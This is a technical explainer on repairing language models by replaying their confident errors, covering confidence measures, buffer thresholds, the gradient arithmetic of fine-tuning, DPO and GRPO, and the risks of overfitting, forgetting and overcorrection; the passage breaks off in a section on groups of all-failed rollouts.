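# Replaying a language model's high-confidence failures to repair them: choosing hard cases and the risk of overfitting

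## What does it mean to replay a language model's confident errors?

Failure replay is a method of repairing a language model by reusing questions it answered wrongly, either as training data or as material in the prompt. A narrower form uses only the confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose confidence score is above a stated threshold. The score measures how strongly the model favours its answer. Developers derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement between repeated answers, or the model's stated confidence.

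These errors deserve separate treatment because a common safeguard, sending low-confidence answers to a person for checking, misses them. Most research on repair, however, collects either errors of any kind or hard cases, which are examples the model often gets wrong or on which its training loss is high. A question on which the model switches between five answers is a hard case but not a confident error, so results about hard cases may not apply to confident errors.

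### How training changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. For example, a developer might ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.92 and "Canberra" 0.05. For simplicity, this example treats each name as a single token. The model would answer "Sydney" nearly every time.

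The loss measures how far the model is from the text the developer wants. For one token it is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, so the loss on "Canberra" is about 3.0 and would fall to about 0.16 if the probability rose to 0.85. Training repeatedly calculates which small change to each of the model's weights would lower the loss, then makes that change. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples after the main training is over. LoRA, a popular version that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Either way, every question runs through the same weights, so a step that makes "Canberra" more likely for this question will also shift other answers, usually by a little.

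Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reduced it to a single loss, known as DPO. Let g stand for the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before. The loss on a pair is then

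loss = −log σ( β × (g of the better answer − g of the worse answer) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how tightly the training holds the model to the reference copy. Lowering this loss pushes the better answer up and the worse one down, and the push is strongest on pairs where the model, measured against the reference, still leans the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate. For the Australian question the pair would be "Canberra" over "Sydney", so the wrong answer enters the training data explicitly, which it does not in ordinary fine-tuning.

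Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. The model produces its own responses, called rollouts, and a scoring rule rewards them. Where a program can check the answer, the rule is simple: Guo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Failures into Value*, describe the usual verifier, which extracts the final answer, compares it with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method that most of the later work on replaying failed attempts builds on, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for one question (64 in the original experiments) and gives each an advantage:

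advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

Suppose the developer samples eight rollouts for the Australian question and one gives the right answer, "Canberra". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. With four right and four wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among the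 method's biases.

But if the model answers "Sydney" in all eight rollouts, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the answers contribute nothing to the update. With a 5% chance of "Canberra" per rollout, this happens about two times in three; with a 1% chance, it happens more than nine times in ten. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Plain GRPO therefore gets the least training signal from the errors the model makes most consistently.

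### The repair loop

With these pieces a developer can build a loop. The Australian question passes through it as follows.

1. The developer runs the model on several thousand factual questions with known answers. The question about Australia's capital is one of them.
2. A script scores every answer for correctness and for confidence. "Sydney" is wrong, and its confidence is 0.92.
3. Wrong answers above the threshold, say 0.8, go into the failure buffer, a store of cases for later use. "Sydney" goes in. A wrong answer at 0.35 stays out, even if the question is a hard case.
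4. The developer attaches a correction. For fine-tuning this is the right answer, "Canberra"; for DPO it is the pair; for GRPO the question and a checker are enough.
5. Training replays the stored cases mixed with other data. One batch might hold a quarter buffer cases and three quarters ordinary examples. The ordinary share is general replay, and its purpose is to preserve everything the developer did not set out to change.
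6. The developer tests the new model on the stored question, on rewordings of it, on other capitals and on unrelated tasks.
7. Cases that the model now answers correctly leave the buffer, perhaps after several passes in a row. The loop starts again with the changed model, whose errors will be somewhat different ones.

Published systems follow parts of this loop but most often leave out the confidence score. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran two models of about eight billion parameters on mathematical and medical questions and split the responses by correctness. A second language model then revised each wrong response as lightly as possible, and the correct responses were used to protect existing behaviour. Because they sorted by correctness alone, their repair sets include errors whatever the model's confidence. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues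 (2026) also selected by correctness alone, but they built a failure buffer. Tasks enter it when the model fails them and leave after a run of passes, or after a run of failures, since such tasks may be beyond repair. Their loop rewrites a playbook of instructions in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

Guo and colleagues score confidence as the geometric mean of a rollout's token probabilities, but they use the score to exclude the most confident failures rather than select them. Their buffer admits only failures that score between 0.2 and 0.9, so it would reject the Sydney answer, which scored 0.92. They argue that an error made with such high confidence produces almost no gradient when training penalizes it. If they are right, the errors a developer most wants to repair are poorly suited to at least one kind of replay.

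### Three kinds of harm

A repair can fail by overfitting to the buffer, which means that the model gets the stored cases right but not new cases of the same kind. For example, the repaired model might answer "Canberra" to the exact question about Australia's capital in the buffer, but still answer "Sydney" when the question is reworded. It might also answer "Istanbul" for the capital of Turkey, making the same mistake of taking the largest city for the capital.

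Forgetting is the loss of answers or skills the model had before the repair. For example, the model might now name the wrong capital for Norway or do worse at arithmetic.

Overcorrection means that the model applies the repaired behaviour to similar-looking cases where that behaviour is wrong. For example, a model trained to answer that Canberra is Australia's capital might also name Canberra as Australia's largest city, or name Alexandria as Egypt's capital because it has learned to avoid a country's largest city. In safety training, the standard example is a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests and then refuses harmless ones that share a few words with them. Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which the repair extends to too few cases, so fixing one can easily cause the other.

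Measuring the harms separately takes planning. *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a formal version of the loop, in which a small question-answering model was given a stream of unfamiliar questions and trained on the ones it got wrong. The study measured how many current errors each update fixed, along with the model's accuracy on its original training data, earlier questions from the stream, incoming questions, and held-out questions from the same sources. Plain fine-tuning on the errors fixed about 97% of them at once. By the end, accuracy had risen from 31% to 49% on the held-out questions and fallen from 80% to 66% on the original data, so the repair generalised even though the model forgot some of its earlier training. The study used errors of any kind, not only confident ones. None of its five measures isolates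 overcorrection, which would need test questions chosen to resemble the repaired ones.

A single benchmark score can hide which kind of harm occurred. In one of the *RESCUE* experiments, LoRA fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 0% to 65.5% on a repair set of medical questions it had failed, while its accuracy on the whole medical benchmark fell from 59% to 57%. The overall score doesn't show whether the corrections failed to carry over to new questions, or carried over while the model lost other correct answers. The effect on general accuracy also varies widely between models. When Liu and colleagues applied LoRA to failed school-mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy on the general test fell from 73% to 50%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 80% to 88%.

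### Where the idea comes from

Replay and the worries about it are much older than language models. Long-Ji Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, trained simulated creatures to find food and avoid enemies. The learning algorithms of the time used each experience once and discarded it, which is wasteful when some experiences are rare or hard to obtain. Lin's method, experience replay, stored experiences and presented them to the algorithm repeatedly. The creatures learned much faster with replay, though their final performance was about the same.

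Lin also warned that replaying one experience too often makes the network too specific to it. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty four times out of five. An agent that escapes the penalty once, and then trains on that occasion many times, will come to treat the action as harmless. Lin partly remedied this by replaying only a handful of episodes after each game, drawn at random from the latest hundred, favoring recent ones.

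Lin's successors asked which memories to replay. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, favoured those with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the network predicted for a situation and the better estimate available one step later. This is probably the closest ancestor of selecting confident errors, since both look for predictions that turned out badly wrong, but it measures only the size of the surprise. Always taking the largest error had two drawbacks. Random noise in the rewards could pass for a valuable lesson, and the network saw the same few memories again and again, which invited overfitting. (A language-model buffer has its own version of the noise problem: a mistake in the answer key turns a confident correct answer into a confident error.)

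Schaul and colleagues therefore drew memories at random, with a probability proportional to the priority raised to a power α. When α is 0, every memory is equally likely to be drawn, and higher values favor surprising memories more strongly. To correct the bias this introduces, they gave memories that were drawn more often less weight in each update. Added to a standard game-playing system, the method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

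Computer vision researchers developed nearly all of this repair loop independently. In the 1990s they trained face detectors by running them over images, collecting the false alarms, adding these to the training set and training again. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, found that loop too slow for deep networks because the model isn't updated during the search for errors. They moved the search inside each training step, where their method computes the loss on all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images, then trains on the 128 or so with the highest loss. With one of the networks they tested, this raised detection accuracy by 2.4 points over the earlier hand-designed sampling rules. The method selects regions by their loss, whether or not the model was confident about them. They also had to remove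 near-duplicates, because overlapping regions have similar losses and would be counted several times. A replay buffer with twenty phrasings of the same question would have much the same problem.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used stored errors to make classifiers rely less on shortcuts. A classifier trained on photographs of birds, for example, may learn to recognise water in the background and so fail on waterbirds standing on land. Their method trains a first model briefly, lists the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model in which those examples count extra. Over four image and text datasets, accuracy on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points on average, and overall accuracy fell by 4.2. The overall loss comes from giving a minority of examples more influence on training. It is not forgetting in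 the strict sense, because the second model does not inherit the first one's weights.

Two checks by Liu and colleagues are relevant to a failure buffer, though both used only the bird photographs and covered misclassified examples of any confidence. When they replaced each stored error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The particular errors hardly mattered; they served to identify a kind of case that training had neglected. When the team refreshed the list of errors during the second training, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with a refresh every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% with one every 10. A repair loop that rebuilds its buffer after every round also refreshes its list of errors, and how often it should do so is an open choice.

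## Which errors count as confident, and are they harder to correct?

Whether a wrong answer enters the failure buffer depends on how the developer measures confidence and where they set the threshold. Neither choice is standard, and common measures often give conflicting results for the same answer.

### Measuring confidence

The most direct measure is the probability of the answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

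P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Long answers score low even when the model strongly favours them, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Some researchers therefore use only p₁, since the first token is usually where the model settles on one name over another. Others take the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Scoring an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities removes the penalty for length but biases the score toward longer answers. Once a model has written the start of a name, the remaining tokens are nearly certain, and they pull the average up. If the first token has a probability of 0.55 and ten almost certain ones follow, the geometric mean is about 0.95.

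Agreement measures confidence without access to token probabilities. The developer samples several answers to the same question and calculates the share that match the most common one. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups.

The remaining measures ask the model to judge its own answer. For P(true), the developer shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and calculates

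P(true) = P("True") ÷ (P("True") + P("False"))

For stated confidence, the model simply writes a percentage, either along with its answer or afterwards.

Suppose a model answers "Istanbul" when asked for the capital of Turkey. The name splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.55, 0.99 and 0.99, and the buffer has a threshold of 0.8. With these and a few other invented figures, the measures have the following values.

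| Measure | Calculation | Score | Enters the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.55 | 0.55 | No |
| Whole answer | 0.55 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.54 | No |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.54 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Agreement | "Istanbul" in 6 of 10 samples | 0.60 | No |
| P(true) | 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.52) | 0.35 | No |
| Stated confidence | the model writes "95%" | 0.95 | Yes |

Stated confidence has the most uneven record. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between stated confidence and accuracy across a range of untrained models and datasets. Training raised the correlation to 0.73, but a probe read that estimate from the network's internal activations instead of its text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reported usable figures from asking Google's Gemma 3 27B for its confidence. A random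 right answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one about 74% of the time, against 76% for token probabilities. A developer should probably run this check on the model they plan to use before relying on its stated confidence to build a buffer.

### Where to put the threshold

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use a fixed threshold, a geometric mean of at least 0.95. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, let the threshold vary with the model. They take its average confidence on the questions it answers correctly, and call any error above that average a delusion. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, look for the threshold T that minimises

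(wrong answers scoring above T) + (right answers scoring below T)

over equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In one of their tests, on Mistral-7B with first-token probability, T came out at 0.5. The Istanbul answer would pass that threshold with 0.55, and fall well short of Huang and colleagues' with 0.81. Percentages from these studies therefore can't be compared directly.

A fixed threshold allows comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw versions made between 38 and 104 errors with confidence of 0.95 or above. The assistants made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many, depending on the model. Chat formatting explains part of the increase, but three assistants given the same kind of bare prompt as the raw models still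 made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that post-training makes confidence less reliable, using methods that ask the model for its confidence. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that standard GRPO also lets wrong rollouts grow more confident during training.

Xu and colleagues' results show how much depends on the measure. They tested models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and calculated the share of each model's errors that counted as delusions:

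| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 25.5% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement | 20.1% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| P(true) | 35.3% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Stated with the answer | 62.0% | 77.8% | 29.8% |
| Stated afterwards | 69.1% | 76.7% | 28.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, which got about 40% of the questions wrong, a buffer of confident errors could hold a fifth of its failures or more than three quarters of them, depending on how confidence is measured. The figures for stated confidence are high in the two small models, probably because their stated confidence is similarly high for nearly every answer. If so, the threshold excludes few of their errors. The measure that gives the largest buffer also varies by model, and for the 72-billion-parameter model it was P(true).

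### Do confident errors resist correction?

Xu and colleagues used several prompts to give models a chance to withdraw their errors. When the prompt merely allowed "I don't know", Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had made a confident error and 18.8% of those on which it had made another error. With the most cautious prompt, it declined 40.3% and 69.7%, respectively.

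They then fine-tuned models on sets built from 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, replacing each model's wrong answers, confident or not, with "I don't know" and keeping its right answers. The share of refusals ranged from 10% to 90% across the sets. When half the training examples were refusals, Llama declined to answer 72.7% of the test questions it had confidently gotten wrong and 91.3% of the others it had gotten wrong. All three models they trained declined less often on confident errors, at every proportion of refusals and on a second set of questions, though the gap nearly closed when almost all the training examples were refusals.

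This experiment is good evidence that confident errors survive refusal training more often. It is much weaker evidence about failure replay as a repair, because the model learned to decline and never saw the right answer. A model learning to say "I don't know" will probably do so when its confidence is low, and confident errors lack that cue. It doesn't follow that "Canberra" is harder to teach in place of a confident "Sydney" than in place of a hesitant one. The training also caused severe overcorrection. The half-refusal version of Llama declined 56.9% of all TriviaQA test questions, although the original model had got only 28.8% wrong. Even if it declined every one of those, it must also have declined more than a third of the questions the original model answered correctly.

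Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed models their earlier answers and told them to revise anything doubtful or else reply "I insist". The models insisted on their confident errors considerably more often than on the rest.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment helps explain why. Gemma answered a question and stated its confidence, then judged whether its answer was correct, and finally answered again. It endorsed 68% of its wrong answers as correct. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as incorrect but only 27% of those it had endorsed, which also had much higher stated confidence. When it did change a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time in both groups. That works out to around 30% of flagged errors corrected, compared with fewer than 10% of endorsed ones, and nearly all of the difference arose because Gemma changed so few of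 the endorsed answers. Stated confidence was almost useless for predicting which changes would succeed.

So in this experiment it was harder to get the model to flag its confident errors, but once flagged, they were about as easy to correct as the others. This result comes from prompting, and training might work differently. It is still somewhat encouraging for failure replay, since a developer who supplies the correction doesn't need the model to flag the error first. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability did no better than chance at predicting which ones it would flag, so a buffer selected by token probability would not preferentially collect the errors that Gemma fails to flag.

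Outside evidence substantially reduced confident errors. When Xu and colleagues put twenty retrieved passages in the prompt, Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA fell by 65% and its other errors by 68%. The reductions were 68% and 69% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 72% and 55% for Mistral-7B. The models evidently used the evidence even on questions they had answered confidently without it.

Checking against other models worked less well. When the team kept an answer only if at least one of three other models gave the same one, Llama's confident errors fell by only 41%, compared with 64.5% for its other errors. Models are apparently more likely to share confident errors than other errors. That is a problem for any repair loop that uses a second model to write the corrections, since that model may make the same mistake.

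Huang and colleagues tried to remove errors above their stricter 0.95 threshold without retraining. They tested five techniques on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The three that preserved at least 97% of its correct answers removed between 4.8% and 8.3% of the confident errors. Asking the model to reconsider removed 4.9% of them, but also lost almost a fifth of its correct answers. Resampling didn't help much either, because across the assistant models it produced the same wrong name for 68.4% of these errors. Plain GRPO also learns least from errors this stable.

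### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may make a confident error because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact but produces something else. To isolate the second kind, Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times in a plain format and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time. They then asked these questions again with a different opening. In one version, the user was a child with a big school project. In another, which included a few deliberate typos, two students were cramming for a test. The model now answered some questions incorrectly, and its confidence was above the threshold for between 10% and 40% of these errors.

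The confident errors also recurred across openings more often than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under either opening did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5%.

Those openings were chosen to cause mistakes, so a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 prompts that were more natural, such as ordinary requests for help and careful instructions to be accurate. With these prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer were confident, depending on the model and the measure. With a sample of the natural prompts, models went wrong on only about 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, so confident errors affect fewer than one in twenty of the questions a model demonstrably knows.

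*HACK* tested its distinction between missing and existing knowledge by steering the models. The team averaged the internal activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then added the difference to the model's activations as it answered. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already knows the right answer. It corrected about 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those attributed to missing knowledge. The gap supports the distinction, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected. The paper does not break these results down by confidence.

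Simhi and colleagues considered confidence when they tested ways of catching errors and withholding the answer. Methods that relied on the model's uncertainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did better. The best classifier was trained on examples in which they had raised the share of confident errors to 65%. So oversampling confident errors helped train a detector, but it did not change the model's own answers.

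Huang and colleagues' confident errors look less like slips. In over 35% of those from Mistral-7B, the right answer's token ranked below fiftieth among the model's candidates, and classifiers trained on the internal activations found no sign that the model represented the right answer but failed to output it. This need not contradict the work of Simhi and colleagues, who included only questions the model had already answered correctly, whereas Huang and colleagues included every error with confidence above 0.95. Huang and colleagues also checked the right answer's rank only under the prompt that had produced the error, and the same answer might rank first under another wording.

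The choice of repair depends on whether the model already knows the answer. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" six times out of six when asked plainly for Australia's capital, but "Sydney" when the user mentions a school project. The association is already in the weights, and the model needs to use it in more contexts, so replaying the question with many different openings is a sensible repair. The developer can collect the correct answers from the model itself. If the model never produces "Canberra" under any wording, reinforcement learning will have no correct rollout to reward. The developer then has to supply the fact, either in the prompt or through training, and teaching unfamiliar facts by fine-tuning has its own risks. Asking each question half a dozen times before adding it to the buffer takes little compute and helps tell the two cases apart, though six failures don't prove that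 the knowledge is absent.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, studied what models fail to learn from ordinary fine-tuning. They turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions and found that, on average, models still answered 15.3% of them wrong in more than four runs out of five. One cause was missing knowledge, and another was conflict with what the model had learned before. They identified conflict by looking for wrong choices to which the model gave a probability above a threshold. They write that such high-confidence errors tend to resist correction, but do not report how often fine-tuning corrected them compared with other errors.

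For both causes, Xue and colleagues retrieved documents about the troublesome facts, mixed them into ordinary text at a ratio of one to four, continued pretraining the model on the mixture, and then repeated the fine-tuning. Where knowledge was missing, accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks rose by 9 to 14 points, while extra rounds of fine-tuning alone added little. Where the model had been confidently wrong, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points on four other benchmarks. The smaller gain might mean that confident errors are harder to correct, or only that they were rarer on those benchmarks.

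In the 2026 study most relevant to training, Huang and colleagues found that repetition can itself create confident errors. The DPO loss keeps falling however far apart the better and worse answers get, so training never stops separating them. When they trained Mistral-7B on the same preference pairs for eight passes, the number of errors it made with confidence above 0.95 rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then added a ceiling to the loss, beyond which a pair has no further effect, and set it lower where the reference model was less certain. After eight passes with the ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than with standard DPO, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. The ceiling mostly prevented new errors rather than correcting existing ones, since the capped model had started from 1,591. A developer who replays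 stored pairs many times should therefore count confident errors on new questions after each round, because the replay may be adding to them.

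## How strongly does a confident error push the model's weights?

How strongly a confident error pushes the weights depends on the training objective. Fine-tuning on the right answer pushes them harder for a confident error than for a hesitant one. Penalising the wrong answer pushes them harder for a hesitant error, and DPO starts by pushing equally hard for both. All of this follows from the last step of the model's computation, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

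These raw scores are known as logits, and the model computes one for every token. If z stands for a logit, the probability of token v is

p(v) = e^z(v) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all tokens)

Training calculates how the objective changes with each logit and passes these gradients back through the network to update the weights. If the gradients are close to zero for every logit, the weights barely move.

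To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model can give only three answers when asked for Australia's capital: "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne". In the confident case their probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In the hesitant case they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

### Training on the right answer

The loss in fine-tuning is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, which the formula above turns into

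loss = −z(right) + log(the sum of e^z over all tokens)

The first term changes only with the right answer's logit, at a rate of −1. The second changes with every logit, at a rate equal to that token's probability. The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities minus a "one-hot" target, a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else:

- confident error: (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.95, −0.97, 0.02)
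- hesitant error: (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.45, −0.65, 0.20)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "Canberra" goes up and the other two go down. The push on both "Sydney" and "Canberra" is stronger when the error is confident.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains the difference by recasting fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 divided by the token's probability for the right token and 0 for every other token. The reward for "Canberra" is therefore 33 in the confident case and slightly less than 3 in the hesitant one. The larger reward compensates for how rarely the model would produce "Canberra" on its own.

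A confident error gets a harder push, but that doesn't repair it faster, because its logits have further to move. If one step changed the logits by exactly the amounts above, "Canberra" would become the top answer after one step in the hesitant case and after two in the confident case. Each step also changes weights that other answers depend on, so the harder push probably disturbs those answers more.

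### Penalising the wrong answer

Now suppose the model has sampled "Sydney" and training gives that answer an advantage of −1, without revealing the right one. The basic objective is the advantage times the logarithm of the sampled answer's probability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives the push on each logit:

- sampled answer: advantage × (1 − p)
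- any other answer v: −advantage × p(v)

The penalty's pushes on "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" are −0.05, +0.03 and +0.02 in the confident case, and −0.55, +0.35 and +0.20 in the hesitant one. The push against "Sydney" is therefore eleven times weaker when the model is confident. Because the penalty doesn't indicate which answer is right, it can only shift probability to the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have, which is almost none in the confident case.

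The table shows the probabilities after one step that changes the logits by exactly these amounts.

| | Confident error | Hesitant error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sydney 0.95, Canberra 0.03 | Sydney 0.45, Canberra 0.35 |
| After one step on the right answer | Sydney 0.79, Canberra 0.17 | Sydney 0.26, Canberra 0.60 |
| After one penalty on "Sydney" | Sydney 0.946, Canberra 0.032 | Sydney 0.26, Canberra 0.50 |

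The weak push is useful because most tokens in a wrong response are ordinary words and correct grammar. The model rightly gives these tokens probabilities close to 1, so a penalty on the whole response barely changes them. Penalties can still teach a model a good deal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model only on its wrong rollouts, whatever their confidence. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that GRPO reached using both right and wrong rollouts. But a penalty also has little effect on confident mistakes, for the same reason that it barely changes the model's grammar.

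*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that when training penalises an error, the most probable alternative gets the largest boost. This helps if that alternative is the right answer. But in many of Huang and colleagues' confident errors, the right answer ranked far down the list, so penalising those errors would mainly promote other wrong answers.

Penalising an answer other than the model's most probable one can strengthen a confident error. If the model in the confident case samples "Melbourne", the penalty lowers the logit for "Melbourne" by 0.98 and raises the logit for "Sydney" by 0.95. After one step, the probability of "Sydney" has risen to 0.98 and that of "Canberra" has fallen to 0.01. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and notes that DPO and GRPO both apply negative gradients of this kind. Replay adds to the risk because a stored wrong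 answer may no longer be the model's most probable one by the time training penalises it.

Simple choice problems show how long a confident error can last. In a simulation with a deliberately bad starting point, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) found that basic reinforcement learning stayed near an inferior choice for about eight million updates. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace such delays to the same squeezing, in which penalties on the other bad choices reinforce the dominant one. Their remedy weights each update by the advantage times how surprising the choice was. They proved that this method escapes much faster in simple choice problems, and it recovered faster in a small image-classification test. Neither result involves a language model.

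### Does the push scale as p(1 − p)?

Guo and colleagues keep very confident failures out of their buffer and justify this with a different formula. They write that the push on a penalised token is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This product is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues derive the same product from a simplified loss that uses the probability instead of its logarithm.

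GRPO uses neither. Its objective contains the ratio p ÷ p_old, where p_old is the token's probability recorded when the model sampled the rollout. The push is then

advantage × p(1 − p) ÷ p_old

Guo and colleagues' derivation treats 1 ÷ p_old as part of a constant and drops it, but 1 ÷ p_old varies from token to token. On the first update after sampling, p_old equals p, so 1 ÷ p_old cancels the factor p and leaves 1 − p.

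The correction matters only at the low end of Guo and colleagues' confidence range. A token with probability 0.95 gets a push of about 0.05 under either formula, so their reason for rejecting very confident failures still holds. For a token with probability 0.05, the corrected push is 0.95 instead of about 0.05. Weak gradients are therefore no reason to reject the least confident failures, though Guo and colleagues also object that these are often incoherent.

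With fresh rollouts, the model samples the wrong answer with probability p, and each such sample gets a push proportional to 1 − p, so the average push is proportional to p(1 − p). With a failure buffer, the developer decides how often to replay each case, so that frequency no longer has to depend on p.

The ratio also matters if the model has changed since the case was stored. Suppose the model gave a wrong token a probability of 0.45 then and gives it 0.90 now. The ratio is 2, so the push is 2 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.20, twice what a fresh sample would get. If the probability has fallen instead, GRPO's cap on updates, with a common setting, stops the penalty once the token has lost more than a fifth of its recorded probability.

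These formulas describe single tokens, while a buffer usually scores a whole response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose a wrong solution has 200 tokens, of which 196 have a probability of 0.99 and four have 0.40. Although its confidence is 0.97, each of the four uncertain tokens gets a push of 0.60, against 0.01 for each of the rest, and together the four receive more than half of the total. The weak-gradient argument is therefore much stronger for one-word answers than for long solutions. A strong push isn't necessarily useful, because it falls on the tokens the model was uncertain about, and the actual mistake may be a step to which it gave a probability of 0.99.

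### Preference pairs

Recall that in the DPO loss, g is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference copy. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive gives each pair the weight

β × σ( β × (g of the worse answer − g of the better answer) )

At the start of training, the model and the reference copy are identical, so every g is log 1 = 0. Since σ(0) is one half, every pair starts with the weight β/2. The pair that prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" therefore starts with the same weight whether the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 or 0.45. The weight changes only as the model moves away from the reference copy.

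For one-token answers, confidence drops out of the rest of the gradient as well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) writes the gradient as the pair's weight times the difference between a part for the better answer and a part for the worse one. Each part is a one-hot list minus the same list of probabilities, so the probabilities cancel. The push is plus the weight on "Canberra", minus the weight on "Sydney" and zero on "Melbourne". (In longer answers the two texts diverge and the cancellation is incomplete.)

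The confident error still needs a larger correction. For "Canberra" to overtake "Sydney", the gap between their logits has to close by log(0.95 ÷ 0.03) = 3.46 in the confident case and by only 0.25 in the hesitant one. The weight shrinks as the gap closes, and it shrinks faster when β is larger. With β at 0.1, the confident pair still has 83% of its starting weight when the order flips. With β at 1, it has only 6%, so training may well end with "Sydney" still ahead.

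Experiments suggest that this often happens. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained three models with DPO on conversations rated by people and followed 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but DPO rarely reversed the order of pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. Mostly it widened the gap in pairs already ranked correctly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, then gave wrongly ranked pairs less weight and got better results than DPO on two tests of chat quality. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also got better results after dropping the pairs with the highest loss.

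None of these three studies selected pairs by confidence, and a model may rank a pair wrongly by only a small margin. Liu et al. and Gao et al. also judged their methods by general chat quality, whereas a developer repairing a known error mainly wants the model to reverse its ranking of that pair. That depends on whether DPO runs long enough, with a low enough β, to overcome the original margin.

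### When every rollout fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, because no reward differs from the group's average.

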